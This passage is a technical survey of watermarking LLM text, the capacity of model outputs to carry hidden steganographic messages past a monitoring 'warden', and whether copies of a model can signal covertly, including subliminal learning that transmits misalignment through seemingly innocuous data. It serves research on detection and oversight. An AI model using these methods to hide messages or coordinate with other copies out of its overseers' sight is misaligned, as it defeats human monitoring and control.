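People edit words rather than bits, and replacing one word can scramble all 17 bits of a token. *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) addresses this problem and also weakens the entropy assumption. Earlier robust schemes needed a fixed share of tokens to have empirical entropy on the order of the logarithm of the vocabulary size, unless the designer knew a lot about the model's distribution in advance. For a vocabulary of 150,000, that logarithm is about 17 bits. The new scheme needs a fixed share of tokens to have at least one bit each, however large the vocabulary, which means the model gave each of those tokens a probability of one half or less.

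The method assigns every token in the vocabulary a random label, 0 or 1. At each step, the software draws two candidate tokens from the model. If their labels differ, it writes the one whose label matches the next bit of the codeword. If the labels are the same, it picks either at random. The codeword looks random, so each candidate is equally likely to be chosen, and the model's probabilities don't change.

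Suppose the model gives two tokens an even chance. The two candidates differ half the time, and different tokens have different labels half the time, so the software can choose between labels in a quarter of cases. In the other three quarters, the label matches by chance half the time. The probability of a match is therefore 1/4 + 3/8, or 5/8, compared with 1/2 when the model is certain of the next token.

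The same labels apply throughout a codeword, so deleting a word doesn't stop the detector from reading the rest. Each new codeword gets new labels. The table shows which edits the watermark survives.

| Kind of edit | Share of tokens | Further condition |
|---|---|---|
| Random substitutions | Any fixed share below half | None beyond strong Learning Parity with Noise |
| Random substitutions and deletions | Below half substituted, below 100% deleted | Matching errors look like independent coin flips, or someone builds a stronger code |
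| Edits chosen by an adversary | A small fixed share | A less standard assumption, and uncertain tokens throughout the text |

"Random substitution" here means that the editor decides in advance what could replace each word in the vocabulary, then changes randomly selected positions. This includes swapping in synonyms from a fixed list or blacking words out, but not a paraphrase that takes account of the sentence. Mazor and colleagues call the coin-flip condition unrealistic, because neighbouring words in natural language depend on each other and vary in entropy. When the edits are chosen rather than random, the watermark survives changes to a share of tokens that is roughly the fourth power of the share of uncertain tokens. If one fifth of tokens are uncertain, that is 0.16%, or one or two edits per thousand tokens, ignoring constants.

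These theorems apply to very long texts. If a fifth of the tokens are choices between two equally likely options and the rest are certain, about 52.5% of labels match the codeword. Even if each check covers only three positions, Christ and Gunn's decoder would need about a billion checks to reach a z-score of 4, and the codeword would need at least as many positions. The result shows what is possible in principle at one bit per uncertain token, but it doesn't provide a usable watermark for a page of text.

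However long the text, one bit of entropy per token can't protect a watermark against an editor who can change any half of the tokens. Suppose every token is an even choice between "zero" and "one". The editor can then reach about half of all possible sequences. Either some of those escape detection, or the detector wrongly flags about half of all random sequences.

The theorem also doesn't cover text in which uncertain tokens become increasingly rare. Christ and colleagues' original scheme can watermark such text, but only if large blocks stay unedited.

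### Using shared randomness well

In texts of ordinary length, the amount of evidence from each token choice matters. Tsur and colleagues treat maximising it as an optimisation problem. At each token, the generator and the detector share a random value s, and a table gives a score to every combination of token and s. The generator can make a token more likely for some values of s and less likely for others, as long as the token's probability averaged over s stays the same. Within that limit, it uses the probabilities that give the highest expected score.

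SimplexWater uses only the scores 0 and 1, so each token has a row of 0s and 1s, with one entry for each value of s. If two tokens had identical rows, a choice between them would provide no evidence of the watermark, so the rows should differ in as many places as possible. Coding theorists study the same problem, because codewords that differ in many places are hard to confuse. Simplex codes solve it by making any two rows differ in just over half their places. For an even choice between two tokens, this raises the average score by about 0.25, and no other table of 0s and 1s does noticeably better in the worst case.

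Tsur and colleagues extend this claim of optimality to lopsided choices, where it fails. They say that no code can guarantee a gain above about 0.015 for a choice between tokens with probabilities 0.97 and 0.03. But a simplex code gives 0.03 for nearly every pair of tokens, because the generator can pick the unlikely token only at values of s where it scores 1 and the likely one scores 0. Only pairs that include the token with a row of all 0s do worse, and a designer can leave that row out.

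HeavyWater draws its scores from a continuous distribution, and the Gumbel watermark is a special case. When one token has probability 0.97 and the other 0.03, the generator writes the unlikely token in the 3% of cases where its score exceeds the likely token's by the most. The evidence comes from these largest differences, so a distribution that occasionally produces very large scores helps detection. Of the distributions Tsur and colleagues tried, the lognormal worked best. Even with ordinary Gumbel scores, detection at these probabilities takes only about a third as much text as with SimplexWater.

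On coding tasks with Llama 2, replacing a green-list watermark with either method raised the −log₁₀ of the p-value, a measure of the strength of the evidence, by up to 250%, with less distortion. On question answering, the two methods needed fewer tokens than the alternatives to reach a p-value of 0.001. The theory assumes a new random s every time, but in practice s is computed from earlier tokens, so both methods share the Gumbel watermark's weakness when tokens repeat.

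### What companies use in late 2026

The EU's duty to label AI-generated content took effect on 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *AI-generated label becomes mandatory in the EU*, 2026). Systems already on the market had until 2 December (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable format. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible, but the article doesn't require a watermark to be undetectable in the cryptographic sense. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower cap for smaller companies.

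A voluntary code sets out practical steps, and *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Munch, 2026) dates it to 10 June. Anthropic has signed the code and, in *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, commits to marking text from every Claude model launched in the EU since 2 August.

IT-Online reports that Claude's watermark is a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes SynthID-Text as a keyed sampler designed for large production systems. The sampler draws several candidate tokens from the model and runs a knockout tournament in which keyed random scores decide each match. When the model is certain, all the candidates are the same token and the tournament changes nothing. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic explains how Claude's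 new text watermark works, flags its limitations* likewise reports that the key acts where Claude has several equally natural ways to continue.

Critics say the watermark must make Claude's writing worse. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, summarises a reply from Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the code. She says quality suffers only in very short texts, with a threshold of 200 tokens, or about 150 words. Anthropic says readers can't tell marked text from unmarked text. This claim is weaker than undetectability, which requires that even a program comparing thousands of responses can't tell them apart.

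Two hundred tokens is also a short text for a detector. With Gumbel scores, a text of that length needs an average entropy of 0.36 nats per token, about half a bit, to reach an expected z-score of 4. Yang and colleagues' branching factor of 1.23 for distilled reasoning models corresponds to 0.21 nats, which would give an expected z-score of 2.3. SynthID-Text uses different scores, so its figures will differ, but short factual answers contain few uncertain tokens for any such method to use.

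*Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledges detection can fail on text that is too short, heavily rewritten or mixed with other writing. A person's own writing may also carry the mark if Claude only proofread, formatted or translated it, even though Article 50(2) exempts standard editing assistance. A positive result is therefore evidence that Claude processed the text, but it doesn't establish who wrote it.

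## How many hidden bits can a model's output carry?

A watermark conveys a single bit, whether the text is marked or not, but the same uncertain tokens can carry a whole message. Steganography is hiding a message in ordinary-looking text so that nobody notices it. A text's capacity is the largest number of bits it can hide under stated conditions.

Capacity depends heavily on whether the text arrives unchanged. Rinberg and colleagues note that even the highest-throughput watermarks built to survive editing embed only about one bit per block of text, where each block needs roughly 128 bits of empirical entropy. Steganographic schemes, which usually assume that nobody edits the text, can embed almost one bit for each bit of entropy in the response.

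### The prisoners' problem

In 1984, Gustavus Simmons described two prisoners, Alice and Bob, who want to plan an escape. A warden, Eve, reads all their messages and blocks the exchange if anything looks suspicious. Encryption alone doesn't help, because an encrypted message looks suspicious. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026) uses this scenario to introduce 148 methods for hiding messages in text. In the usual version with a language model, Alice and Bob share a secret key and the same model, and Alice sends text that the model wrote. Eve knows everything about the method except the key.

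In 1998, Christian Cachin gave a precise meaning to "looks innocent". Eve has to decide whether a text comes from the distribution C of innocent texts or from the distribution S of texts with hidden messages. Cachin measured security by the KL divergence between them:

D(C‖S) = Σₓ C(x) log( C(x) / S(x) )

Here x ranges over whole texts, not single tokens. If the divergence is zero, the two distributions are identical, so Eve can only guess and the scheme is perfectly secure. The innocent distribution comes first, the reverse of the order in earlier sections, but the order doesn't affect when the divergence is zero.

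Perfect security once had little practical use. Wang and Moulin (2007) noted in *Perfectly Secure Steganography* that the few schemes that achieved it had a vanishing rate, meaning the number of hidden bits per unit of text shrank towards zero. Language models changed this by giving Alice and Bob an explicit probability for every possible text. Current schemes generate their random numbers from a short key, so strictly speaking they are secure only against efficient tests, as undetectable watermarks are.

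The guarantee also depends on what Eve expects to see. In most of this research, C is the model's own output. A divergence of zero then means the text looks like the model's ordinary writing, which may not be enough if Alice is supposed to have written it herself. Yan and colleagues list this among the field's unrealistic assumptions.

### Why entropy is the limit

Suppose Alice wants to send m random bits, chosen independently of the key. Three steps show that a perfectly secure scheme can't carry more bits than the entropy of the model's output:

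1. Bob knows the key and reads the message from the text. For any given key, different messages therefore need different texts, so the text must be at least as uncertain as the message: m ≤ H(text | key).
2. Knowing the key can't increase the average uncertainty about the text: H(text | key) ≤ H(text).
3. Eve doesn't know the key. If the scheme is perfectly secure, the texts she sees have the model's ordinary distribution, so H(text) is the entropy H of the model's output.

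Together these give m ≤ H. For example, if a model answers a question in one of four equally likely ways, an answer can carry 2 bits. A fifth message would need an answer that the model never gives. If the model answers "yes" 97% of the time and "no" 3% of the time, the limit is 0.19 bits per answer, and Alice needs more than five answers on average to send one bit.

The entropy of a whole response is the sum of the expected entropies of its next-token distributions, so capacity adds up token by token. This capacity is an average, so a response that happens to contain unlikely tokens can carry more bits than the average, and one made up of the model's most likely tokens carries fewer.

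### Why schemes can approach the limit

Ordinary sampling turns random bits into text, and anyone who knows the model's probabilities can partly recover those bits from the text. Suppose the sampler draws a random number between 0 and 1 and uses it to pick a token that has probability one quarter. The token shows which quarter of the range the number fell in, which gives 2 bits of information about it. In general, a token with probability p reveals −log₂ p bits about the random number, and the average of this quantity is the entropy.

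Good encryption makes a message look like random bits to anyone without the key. If encrypted bits replace the sampler's random bits, the text keeps its ordinary distribution. The receiver can recompute the model's probabilities, recover the bits and decrypt them. *Shifting-Merging* (Bai, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of this argument to prove that its scheme, ShiMer, has zero KL divergence from the model's ordinary distribution. Adding a uniformly random number between 0 and 1 to any fixed number, and wrapping round at 1, gives another uniformly random number, so the message doesn't change the distribution the sampler draws from.

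Hiding a message in a model's output is data compression in reverse. A compressor turns predictable text into a shorter string of random-looking bits, and the matching decompressor turns random bits into text. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (Yan and Murawaki, 2026) adapts a classic compression method and uses around 100% of the available entropy with a KL divergence of zero. With GPT-2, a small model from 2019, the scheme embedded up to 1,555 bits per second.

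Earlier schemes fell short partly because of rounding. A token rarely carries a whole number of bits, and a scheme that reads whole bits from each token loses the fraction. If two possible tokens have probabilities 0.60 and 0.40, the first carries 0.74 bits and the second 1.32. These round down to 0 and 1, so the scheme gets at most 0.4 bits per choice on average, out of the 0.97 available. Bai and colleagues avoid most of this loss by accumulating information across tokens.

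### A response of 500 tokens

The following invented response has roughly the skewed entropy that studies find in real text.

| Tokens | Entropy per token | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 400 near-certain | 0.02 bits | 8 bits |
| 100 uncertain | 1.5 bits | 150 bits |
| All 500 | 0.316 bits on average | 158 bits |

About a fifth of the tokens hold 95% of the capacity. The entropy is 0.02 bits when the model chooses between two tokens with probabilities of about 99.8% and 0.2%, and 1.5 bits when one token has a probability of 50% and two others have 25% each. The total of 158 bits is just under 20 bytes, enough for 19 characters of ordinary uncompressed text or a 128-bit encryption key.

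The 400 near-certain tokens still hold 8 bits on average, but the amount varies widely between responses. If each token has a 0.19% chance of being the unlikely option, about 47% of responses contain no unlikely tokens, and the 400 tokens in those responses carry only about 1.1 bits in total. In the other responses, each unlikely token adds about 9 bits. Alice therefore can't rely on these positions in any one response, but over 1,000 responses they would hold about 8,000 bits, or a kilobyte.

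A scheme with an entropy threshold would hide bits only at the 100 uncertain tokens and sample the rest normally. It could still hide 150 of the 158 bits and would remain perfectly secure.

### What particular schemes achieve

In *Provably Secure Steganography Based on List Decoding*, Pang and Bai (2026) compare the minimum number of bits that several schemes are proved to carry. They also tested the schemes on versions of Mistral, Qwen2 and Llama 3 with about 7 billion parameters, generating 1,000 responses per test at temperature 1. In the table, H is the entropy per token in bits, and the last column gives the range across the three models.

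| Scheme | Guaranteed bits per token | At H = 1.5 | Guarantee vanishes at | Entropy used in tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meteor | H/2 − 1/2 | 0.25 | H = 1 | 54–63% |
| Group | H − log₂(1 + H ln 2) − 0.0861 | 0.39 | H ≈ 0.56 | 58–62% |
| ShiMer | 2H/3 − 1/5 | 0.80 | H = 0.3 | 72–84% |
| Discop | −log₂ of the top token's probability | Not set by H alone | H = 0 | 40–48% |
| Pang and Bai's scheme | H − √(λ/2ᴺ) / ln 2 | Not set by H alone | Depends on λ and N | 98–99% |

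The number of hidden bits Discop guarantees per token depends on how the probability is divided among the possible tokens. If one token has a 50% probability and two have 25% each, Discop guarantees 1 bit. At a near-certain token in the 500-token example, it guarantees about 0.003 bits, far below the entropy of 0.02 bits.

Pang and Bai's scheme keeps a list of up to 2ᴺ candidate messages, and λ sets the maximum chance of failure allowed in the proof. With about a million candidates (N = 20) and a strict λ of 128, the loss is only 0.016 bits per token. The formula in the table assumes the message is long enough to make fixed overheads negligible.

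These formulas, applied at each position of the 500-token example, guarantee 25 bits for Meteor and 80 for ShiMer, all at the uncertain tokens. Discop's guarantee is about 101 bits if the probabilities at each uncertain token split 50/25/25, and Pang and Bai's is about 150 with the settings above.

A scheme can carry hidden bits even when its guaranteed minimum is zero. Pang and Bai measured an average entropy of 0.67 bits with Meteor on Llama 3. Meteor's formula gives a negative number at that entropy, but Meteor carried 0.36 bits per token in the test.

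The schemes differ mainly in how they handle ambiguity. When one token has most of the probability, many messages lead to that token, so Bob can't yet tell which one Alice sent. Meteor, Group and Discop treat each token separately, so they hide only the part that the possible messages share, or nothing at all. ShiMer combines information from several tokens but skips some positions to avoid ambiguity. Pang and Bai's scheme keeps many candidate messages and uses later tokens to eliminate the wrong ones. A short check at the end identifies the right message. This check uses a fixed amount of entropy, so the scheme is more efficient for longer messages.

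The percentages are less reliable than the ranking. Dividing the reported hidden bits by the reported entropy often gives a different answer, such as 77% instead of 63% for Meteor on Mistral. In 3 of the study's 24 results it gives more than 100%, although schemes that preserve the model's distribution can't exceed that limit. Pang and Bai compute the percentages from the empirical entropy of the texts, and different ways of averaging may explain the rest of the gap. Yan and Murawaki came close to the limit with a different method, which makes it more credible that a scheme can use nearly all the entropy.

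### What reduces capacity in practice

The proofs assume that Bob sees exactly the tokens Alice's model wrote and can compute exactly the same probabilities. Neither assumption is safe.

#### Ambiguous tokenisation

Alice sends text, which Bob has to split into tokens again. *A High-Capacity and Secure Disambiguation Algorithm for Neural Linguistic Steganography* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "mistrust", which can be one token or two, "mis" and "trust". If Bob's tokens differ from Alice's, his model has a different context from then on, and he can lose the rest of the message.

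These mismatches affect few tokens, but many texts contain one. In *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models*, Yan and Murawaki (2025) generated 1,000 texts of each length with three models and split them into tokens again. The table shows the share of texts with at least one mismatch.

| Length in tokens | Llama-2 (English) | Swallow (Japanese) | Qwen2.5 (Chinese) |
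|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3.9% | 3.9% | 8.7% |
| 100 | 17.7% | 9.6% | 18.1% |
| 400 | 53.0% | 34.2% | 66.4% |

Only about 0.2% to 0.5% of tokens in the 400-token texts were affected. The two sets of figures are compatible, because a 0.2% risk at each of 400 tokens gives a 55% risk of at least one mismatch. Some of Llama-2's mismatches came from special markers for the start and end of a text, which different tokenizer settings might have avoided.

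When the researchers hid random 128-bit messages without correcting for this problem, Bob misread about 10% of them with Llama-2, 5% with Swallow and 7% with Qwen2.5. Their reported comparisons cover hiding rates of 2 to 6 bits per token, at which 128 bits take only 21 to 64 tokens. Low entropy also makes errors more likely, because the message needs a longer text. At 0.316 bits per token, it would need about 405 tokens, and the table suggests that between a third and two-thirds of such texts would contain a mismatch.

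Fixing mismatches reduces either security or capacity. Alice's software can remove every token that might cause a mismatch, which guarantees a correct reading but changes the model's distribution. Yan and Murawaki's fix, which works this way, lowered the KL divergence by 48% compared with the best earlier fixes but didn't bring it to zero.

Another repair, SyncPool, preserves the distribution by grouping ambiguous tokens. The message determines the group, and a random number that Alice and Bob share determines the token within it, so that second choice carries no message. According to Yan and colleagues, SyncPool's capacity falls to zero when it has to work with the whole vocabulary. Feng and colleagues recover some of the lost entropy by resolving only the choices that Bob can't distinguish. Their method raised the embedding rate by more than 160% in English and 25% in Chinese, with the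 largest gains when the model had many tokens to choose from.

#### Different machines

Even with the right tokens, Bob may compute slightly different probabilities because of the hardware and software effects mentioned earlier. If Alice's machine puts the boundary between two tokens at 0.5000 and Bob's puts it at 0.5001, they will match any number between those values to different tokens. This rarely happens at any given token, but one error can corrupt everything Bob decodes after it.

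The problem is worse when Alice and Bob use a company's hosted model, because they don't control the machines. Yan and colleagues report that a hosted model's probabilities can vary even for the same prompt. Most schemes also need direct access to the next-token distribution, which many commercial services don't provide. Bob usually needs the prompt as well. If Alice uses a new prompt each time, she has to send it to him separately, over a channel that also needs protection.

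#### Stopping too early

In many experiments, the model stops writing as soon as it has embedded the last bit, often in mid-sentence. Yan and colleagues call the resulting texts obviously unnatural. The security proof also does not cover these texts if an ordinary response would have continued. A response that runs to its natural end avoids this problem but does not use the entropy that remains after the hidden message ends.

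#### Predictable models

The most basic limit on how many hidden bits a model's output can carry is the model's entropy. Pang and Bai measured 0.82 bits per token in ordinary output from Mistral, 1.56 from Qwen2 and 0.62 from Llama 3, so a 500-token response could carry about 410, 780 or 310 bits respectively. Models of similar size and age can differ by a factor of 2.5.

Researchers often say that newer models leave less room for hidden messages. The best evidence is Yang and colleagues' finding that models lose entropy after chat training. That finding concerns how a model is trained rather than when it was released, but if newer models go through more training of this kind, their capacity per token should fall. Pang and Bai's three models can't show a trend over time.

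Reasoning models write much longer texts, so their total capacity can be higher even if each token carries fewer bits. At 0.3 bits per token, a 10,000-token chain of thought would have a capacity of 3,000 bits, about 19 times that of the 500-token example.

### What happens beyond the limit

Alice can still send more bits than the entropy allows if she gives up perfect security, but her texts become improbable. For any given key, m bits require 2ᵐ different texts, one for each message. The probabilities of these texts can't add up to more than 1, so their average empirical entropy must be at least m bits. In the 500-token example, ordinary responses average 158 bits. If Alice doubled the message to 316 bits, her texts would average at least 316 bits, so a typical one would be about 2¹⁵⁸ times less probable than an ordinary response.

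*LLMs can hide text in other text of the same length* (Norelli and Bronstein, 2025) demonstrates a method for hiding one meaningful text inside another with the same number of tokens. In one example, a recipe for roast boar conceals a political attack on Julius Caesar. The method runs on a laptop with an open model of 8 billion parameters.

A hidden text can be as long as its cover text without breaking the limit, because predictable text contains far fewer bits than its length suggests. Suppose the hidden text, like the response, has 500 tokens and 158 bits of entropy. A scheme could compress it to about 158 bits and, in principle, hide it in the response with almost no KL divergence. In Norelli and Bronstein's method, the hidden text instead determines how unusual each token choice must be, even where the cover text has only one sensible continuation.

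Their example is a sentence about the Roman invasions of Britain that has reached "Gaius Julius", where Llama 3 gives "Caesar" a probability above 95%. If the hidden text were a news article that Norelli and Bronstein analysed, the method would write "Caesar" only about 40% of the time, because only about 40% of the article's tokens were the model's first choice. Lowering the top token's probability from 95% to 40% gives a KL divergence from the model's distribution of at least 1.65 bits at that one position, whereas a perfectly secure scheme has a total KL divergence of zero over the entire text.

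The fake texts can nevertheless look plausible. Norelli and Bronstein took 1,000 real Reddit posts, cut them to 85 tokens each, and hid three of them in 100 fake texts each. Llama 3's probabilities for the fakes fell within the range for the real posts, but on average the fakes were less probable than the posts they concealed. Phi-3 showed the same difference. Comparing the fakes with Reddit posts is a lenient test, because human writing varies widely in how predictable it is to a model. A fake that passes as an unusual human post may still be very unlikely as the model's own output.

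The method fails when the hidden text is itself unpredictable. When Norelli and Bronstein tried to hide a hash, a random-looking string of 32 letters and digits (128 bits), in the same kind of recipe, they got a short run of barely connected words. A perfectly secure scheme could hide the same 128 bits, but it would need about 405 tokens of ordinary prose at the average rate of the 500-token example.

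## Can copies of a model signal to each other through ordinary output?

Unlike the prisoners in the last section, two copies of a model working in separate conversations have not agreed on a key and a method in advance. A covert channel, which passes information through outputs not designed to carry it, needs a free choice in the sender's output, a convention that gives each option a meaning, and a receiver able to apply the convention. Uncertain tokens provide the free choice, and the entropy limit derived above caps how much information it can carry.

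A sender can't communicate through its word choices unless the receiver has some idea which code it is using. Suppose the sender answers a yes-or-no question by writing either "big" or "large", and the model finds both equally likely. The choice has a capacity of one bit, and a receiver that knows "big" means yes gets all of it. If the receiver finds the opposite code just as plausible, it still puts the chance of "yes" at 50% after reading the word. With four secrets and four messages, there are 24 possible one-to-one codes. If the sender and receiver each pick one at random, the receiver will decode a quarter of the secrets correctly on average, which is no better than guessing.

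### Why copies may already share a convention

Copies of a model have the same weights, so they share its accidental associations. For example, Zur, Loftus and colleagues, in *It's Owl in the Numbers*, gave Qwen-2.5-7B a system prompt expressing love for the number 23, then asked for its favourite animal. The probability of "cat" rose from 1% to 90%. Similar pairings worked for 12 of the 18 animals they tried.

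They call such pairs entangled tokens and trace them to the way a model scores its vocabulary. The score of token i is the dot product wᵢ · h, where h is the model's final internal vector and wᵢ is a fixed list of weights for that token. If something pushes h a small distance ε along the weights for "owl", the score of "087" changes by

ε (w₀₈₇ · w_owl)

This is zero only if the two lists of weights are at right angles. A model has far more tokens than h has dimensions, so not every pair of lists can be at right angles.

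Every copy of the model associates 23 with cats, which an outsider would not guess. The copies therefore share a convention without having agreed on it. This isn't a channel, however, because the association with cats would also have to make a sending copy write 23, and a stray number in a message would influence a model far less than a system prompt does.

### Subliminal learning

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, found that a trait can pass from one copy of a model to another through data that seem unrelated to it. Their experiment has four steps:

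1. The researchers prompt or fine-tune a model to have some trait, such as a love of owls. This model is the teacher.
2. The teacher continues lists of numbers, and a filter discards any output that breaks a strict format.
3. The researchers fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining numbers.
4. They ask the student questions such as what its favourite animal is.

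The student favoured owls more than the original model did, and more than a control student trained on numbers from a teacher without the trait. Preferences for other animals and for trees passed to students in the same way, as did misalignment, and traits also passed through code and chains of thought. Removing numbers with bad associations, such as 666, did not stop misalignment from spreading. Language models could not reliably find the hidden trait in the data when asked to.

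The size of the effect varies widely. Zur, Loftus and colleagues report a 60% success rate for owls with GPT-4.1 nano. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), the best setting with Qwen2.5-7B's default system prompt raised the model's rate of naming wolves from 8.9% to 50.4%, but there was no effect for dolphins. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), 29.55% of responses from a malicious teacher's student were misaligned.

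The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues trained their students with LoRA, a common method that freezes the model and trains a small add-on. The effect was strongest with add-ons of intermediate size and vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. The wolf rate was 50.4% when the student saw the same system prompt in training and testing, but about 13% when the test had none. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did get transfer by training all the weights of a small model with a simpler optimiser, so the title of Nief and colleagues' paper is too strong. The demonstrations usually take tens of thousands of examples, according to *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026).

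Nobody intends the signal. The teacher is only continuing lists of numbers, and the student never decodes them. The receiving is done by gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the student's weights during training. Cloud and colleagues prove that one sufficiently small step on any output of the teacher moves the student towards it, provided both started from the same weights. Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, gives a derivation for a simple case. Let the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting point by Δ, and let the matrix J hold the slopes of the model's outputs with respect to its weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. Training the student to reduce the squared difference moves its weights in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap of that direction with Δ is

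Δᵀ JᵀJ Δ = |JΔ|²

This can't be negative, and it is positive whenever the two models differ at all on the data, whatever the data are about. The argument needs a shared starting point because it uses the same J for both models. As Madl notes, the theorem doesn't predict how much of a trait will transfer.

#### Different base models

In the original experiments, numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher affected a GPT-4.1 nano student but not a Qwen2.5 one. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o could influence each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint. Cloud and colleagues concluded that the effect requires a shared base model.

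Tang and colleagues have since weakened that conclusion. They trained thousands of students from small Pythia and OLMo models and counted how many favoured the teacher's animal more than every control student did. Chance alone should produce fewer than 5% of such students.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
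| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Traits can also pass between different models, but much more weakly than between copies of the same model. The strongest cross-model results with Pythia often came after training so long that it damaged the student's language ability, so a practical training run might show weaker transfer.

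### What carries the trait?

Zur, Loftus and colleagues propose that preferences pass from teacher to student through entangled tokens, whose probabilities rise together. A teacher that prefers owls gives "owl" a higher probability, which also raises the probability of "087". The number then appears more often in the training data, and a student that learns to write "087" more often also develops a stronger preference for owls. In the original Qwen data, the entangled numbers for most animals did appear more often in that animal's dataset than in the others. When the researchers stopped a GPT-4.1 nano teacher from writing any token with a probability below 5%, owl transfer fell from 60% to about 28%, so rare tokens evidently explain some of the transfer but not all of it.

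In the rival account, transfer depends on divergence tokens, the positions where teachers with different traits would choose different tokens. The main objection to entanglement comes from Schrodi and colleagues, who found that transfer persists when the student trains only on tokens that are not entangled, as recounted in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026). They also found that masking the divergence tokens during training removes most of the transfer, according to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026).

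Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, applied the masking test to ordinary prose. They trained one copy of Qwen3-32B to accept harm to people in pursuit of a goal and another to avoid it. Both copies then answered the same science questions correctly, and these teachers' answers were used to fine-tune students, which were smaller models of other types. A position counted as a divergence token if the teacher that wrote the text would have picked the token there and the other teacher would have picked a different one. About 2% of positions were divergence tokens, often at ordinary words such as "how" or "rather". The table shows the difference in harm avoidance between the two teachers' students, in percentage points.

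| Positions left out of training | Qwen2.5-7B | Granite-4.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7 | 23.5 |
| Random, same number | 27.1 | 26.1 |
| Divergence tokens | 19.6 | 9.5 |

Compared with leaving out random positions, leaving out the divergence tokens removed 28% of the gap for one student and 64% for the other. That is a large effect for 2% of the text, but much of the trait still passed through the rest.

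The random control is also weaker than it looks. Most positions contribute little to training, as in Wang and colleagues' experiments, so dropping a random 2% removes hardly any of the training signal. If divergence tokens tend to have high entropy, dropping them removes more, whether or not they carry the trait. A fairer control would drop other positions with similar entropy.

In *Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models*, the trait is a preference for one answer letter in multiple-choice tests. It passed to the student in seven of eight models, with shifts ranging from under 0.2 to about 10 percentage points. In Qwen2.5-7B, masking the divergence tokens cut the shift to a quarter of its original size, which is within the range of noise. But entanglement also predicted which letters would transfer most strongly, so the divergence-token and entanglement accounts may describe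 the same process.

#### Inside the network

Blank and colleagues found that a prompt about loving cats acts on the teacher much like a steering vector added to its activations, and that the student learns a similar vector. Removing the vector from the teacher while it wrote its numbers eliminated nearly all of the trait's transfer to the student. Undoing the student's change along its own vector removed more than half of the trait it had acquired. Such a vector would shift the scores of many tokens, but the shift would be visible mainly where it changed which token the model chose.

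The evidence on which part of the network carries the effect is mixed. Nief and colleagues recovered most of the effect by switching on the student's add-on only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt, and they traced it to the early layers. The answer-letter bias was in the late layers. Madl argues that the carrier depends on the trait. A preference for a single word spreads through entangled vocabulary. Even when he excluded a company's name from the training targets, the student's probability of writing it rose to 0.40 on average. In one model, removing the overlap between the name's output weights and its neighbours' nearly stopped the rise. Sycophancy, or agreeing with users who are wrong, instead passed through the body of the network.

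Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, provide the best evidence against a simple explanation based on entangled tokens. They compared several measures with the actual transfer among 30 traits at a time, in twelve settings. The effect of adding the teacher's activation change to the student correlated with transfer at 0.35 to 0.81, while a measure based on entangled tokens correlated at only −0.13 to 0.44. The signal is also imprecise, since in 75% of 900 cases another trait increased more than the teacher's own. For example, a teacher that loved emerald increased the student's fondness for green more than for emerald. The student may not have acquired a preference at all. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* points out that when the teacher loves owls, the usual tests can't distinguish a liking for owls from a greater readiness to mention them.

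### Are the carrier tokens high-entropy?

We found no published measurement of next-token entropy at divergence tokens, but there is reason to expect it to be high. If a trait changes the logits only a little, it should change the model's first choice mostly where the top two tokens are nearly tied. When their probabilities are 0.60 and 0.40, changing the first choice takes a shift of only 0.41 in the difference between their logits, compared with 3.5 when they are 0.97 and 0.03.

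That reasoning fails if the models differ a lot. *TIP* (2026), a study of ordinary distillation, gives examples in which the student is confident but the teacher strongly prefers another token, similar to Cui's "silent errors". Someone would have to measure how common such positions are in subliminal learning.

The closest measurement comes from Tang and colleagues, who pooled the first number from each of a teacher's completions and computed the entropy of the pooled numbers. Across eleven small models, lower entropy went with stronger transfer, with a rank correlation of −0.77. But this differs from next-token entropy, because a teacher could put all its probability on one number after each prompt and still write many different numbers across prompts.

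Transfer depended partly on which numbers were common, as the entanglement account predicts, and entropy wasn't the cause. The researchers replaced the numbers in ordinary sequences with random draws that matched the teacher's frequencies. In three Pythia models, these synthetic lists kept 40% to 92% of the transfer, although the numbers no longer depended on the prompt or on each other. The researchers then reassigned the frequencies among numbers with the same number of digits. This left the entropy unchanged, but transfer fell nearly to the control level in five of six comparisons. In four larger OLMo models, the synthetic lists kept only 5% to 36% of the transfer, so frequencies explain less there.

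A teacher can pass on a preference without any randomness in its writing. Nief and colleagues found that a love of cats passed best when the teacher always wrote its most likely token, which leaves no entropy once the prompt is fixed. A love of eagles passed better at a higher temperature. They suggest that the teacher's confidence at divergent digits explains the difference, but did not test this.

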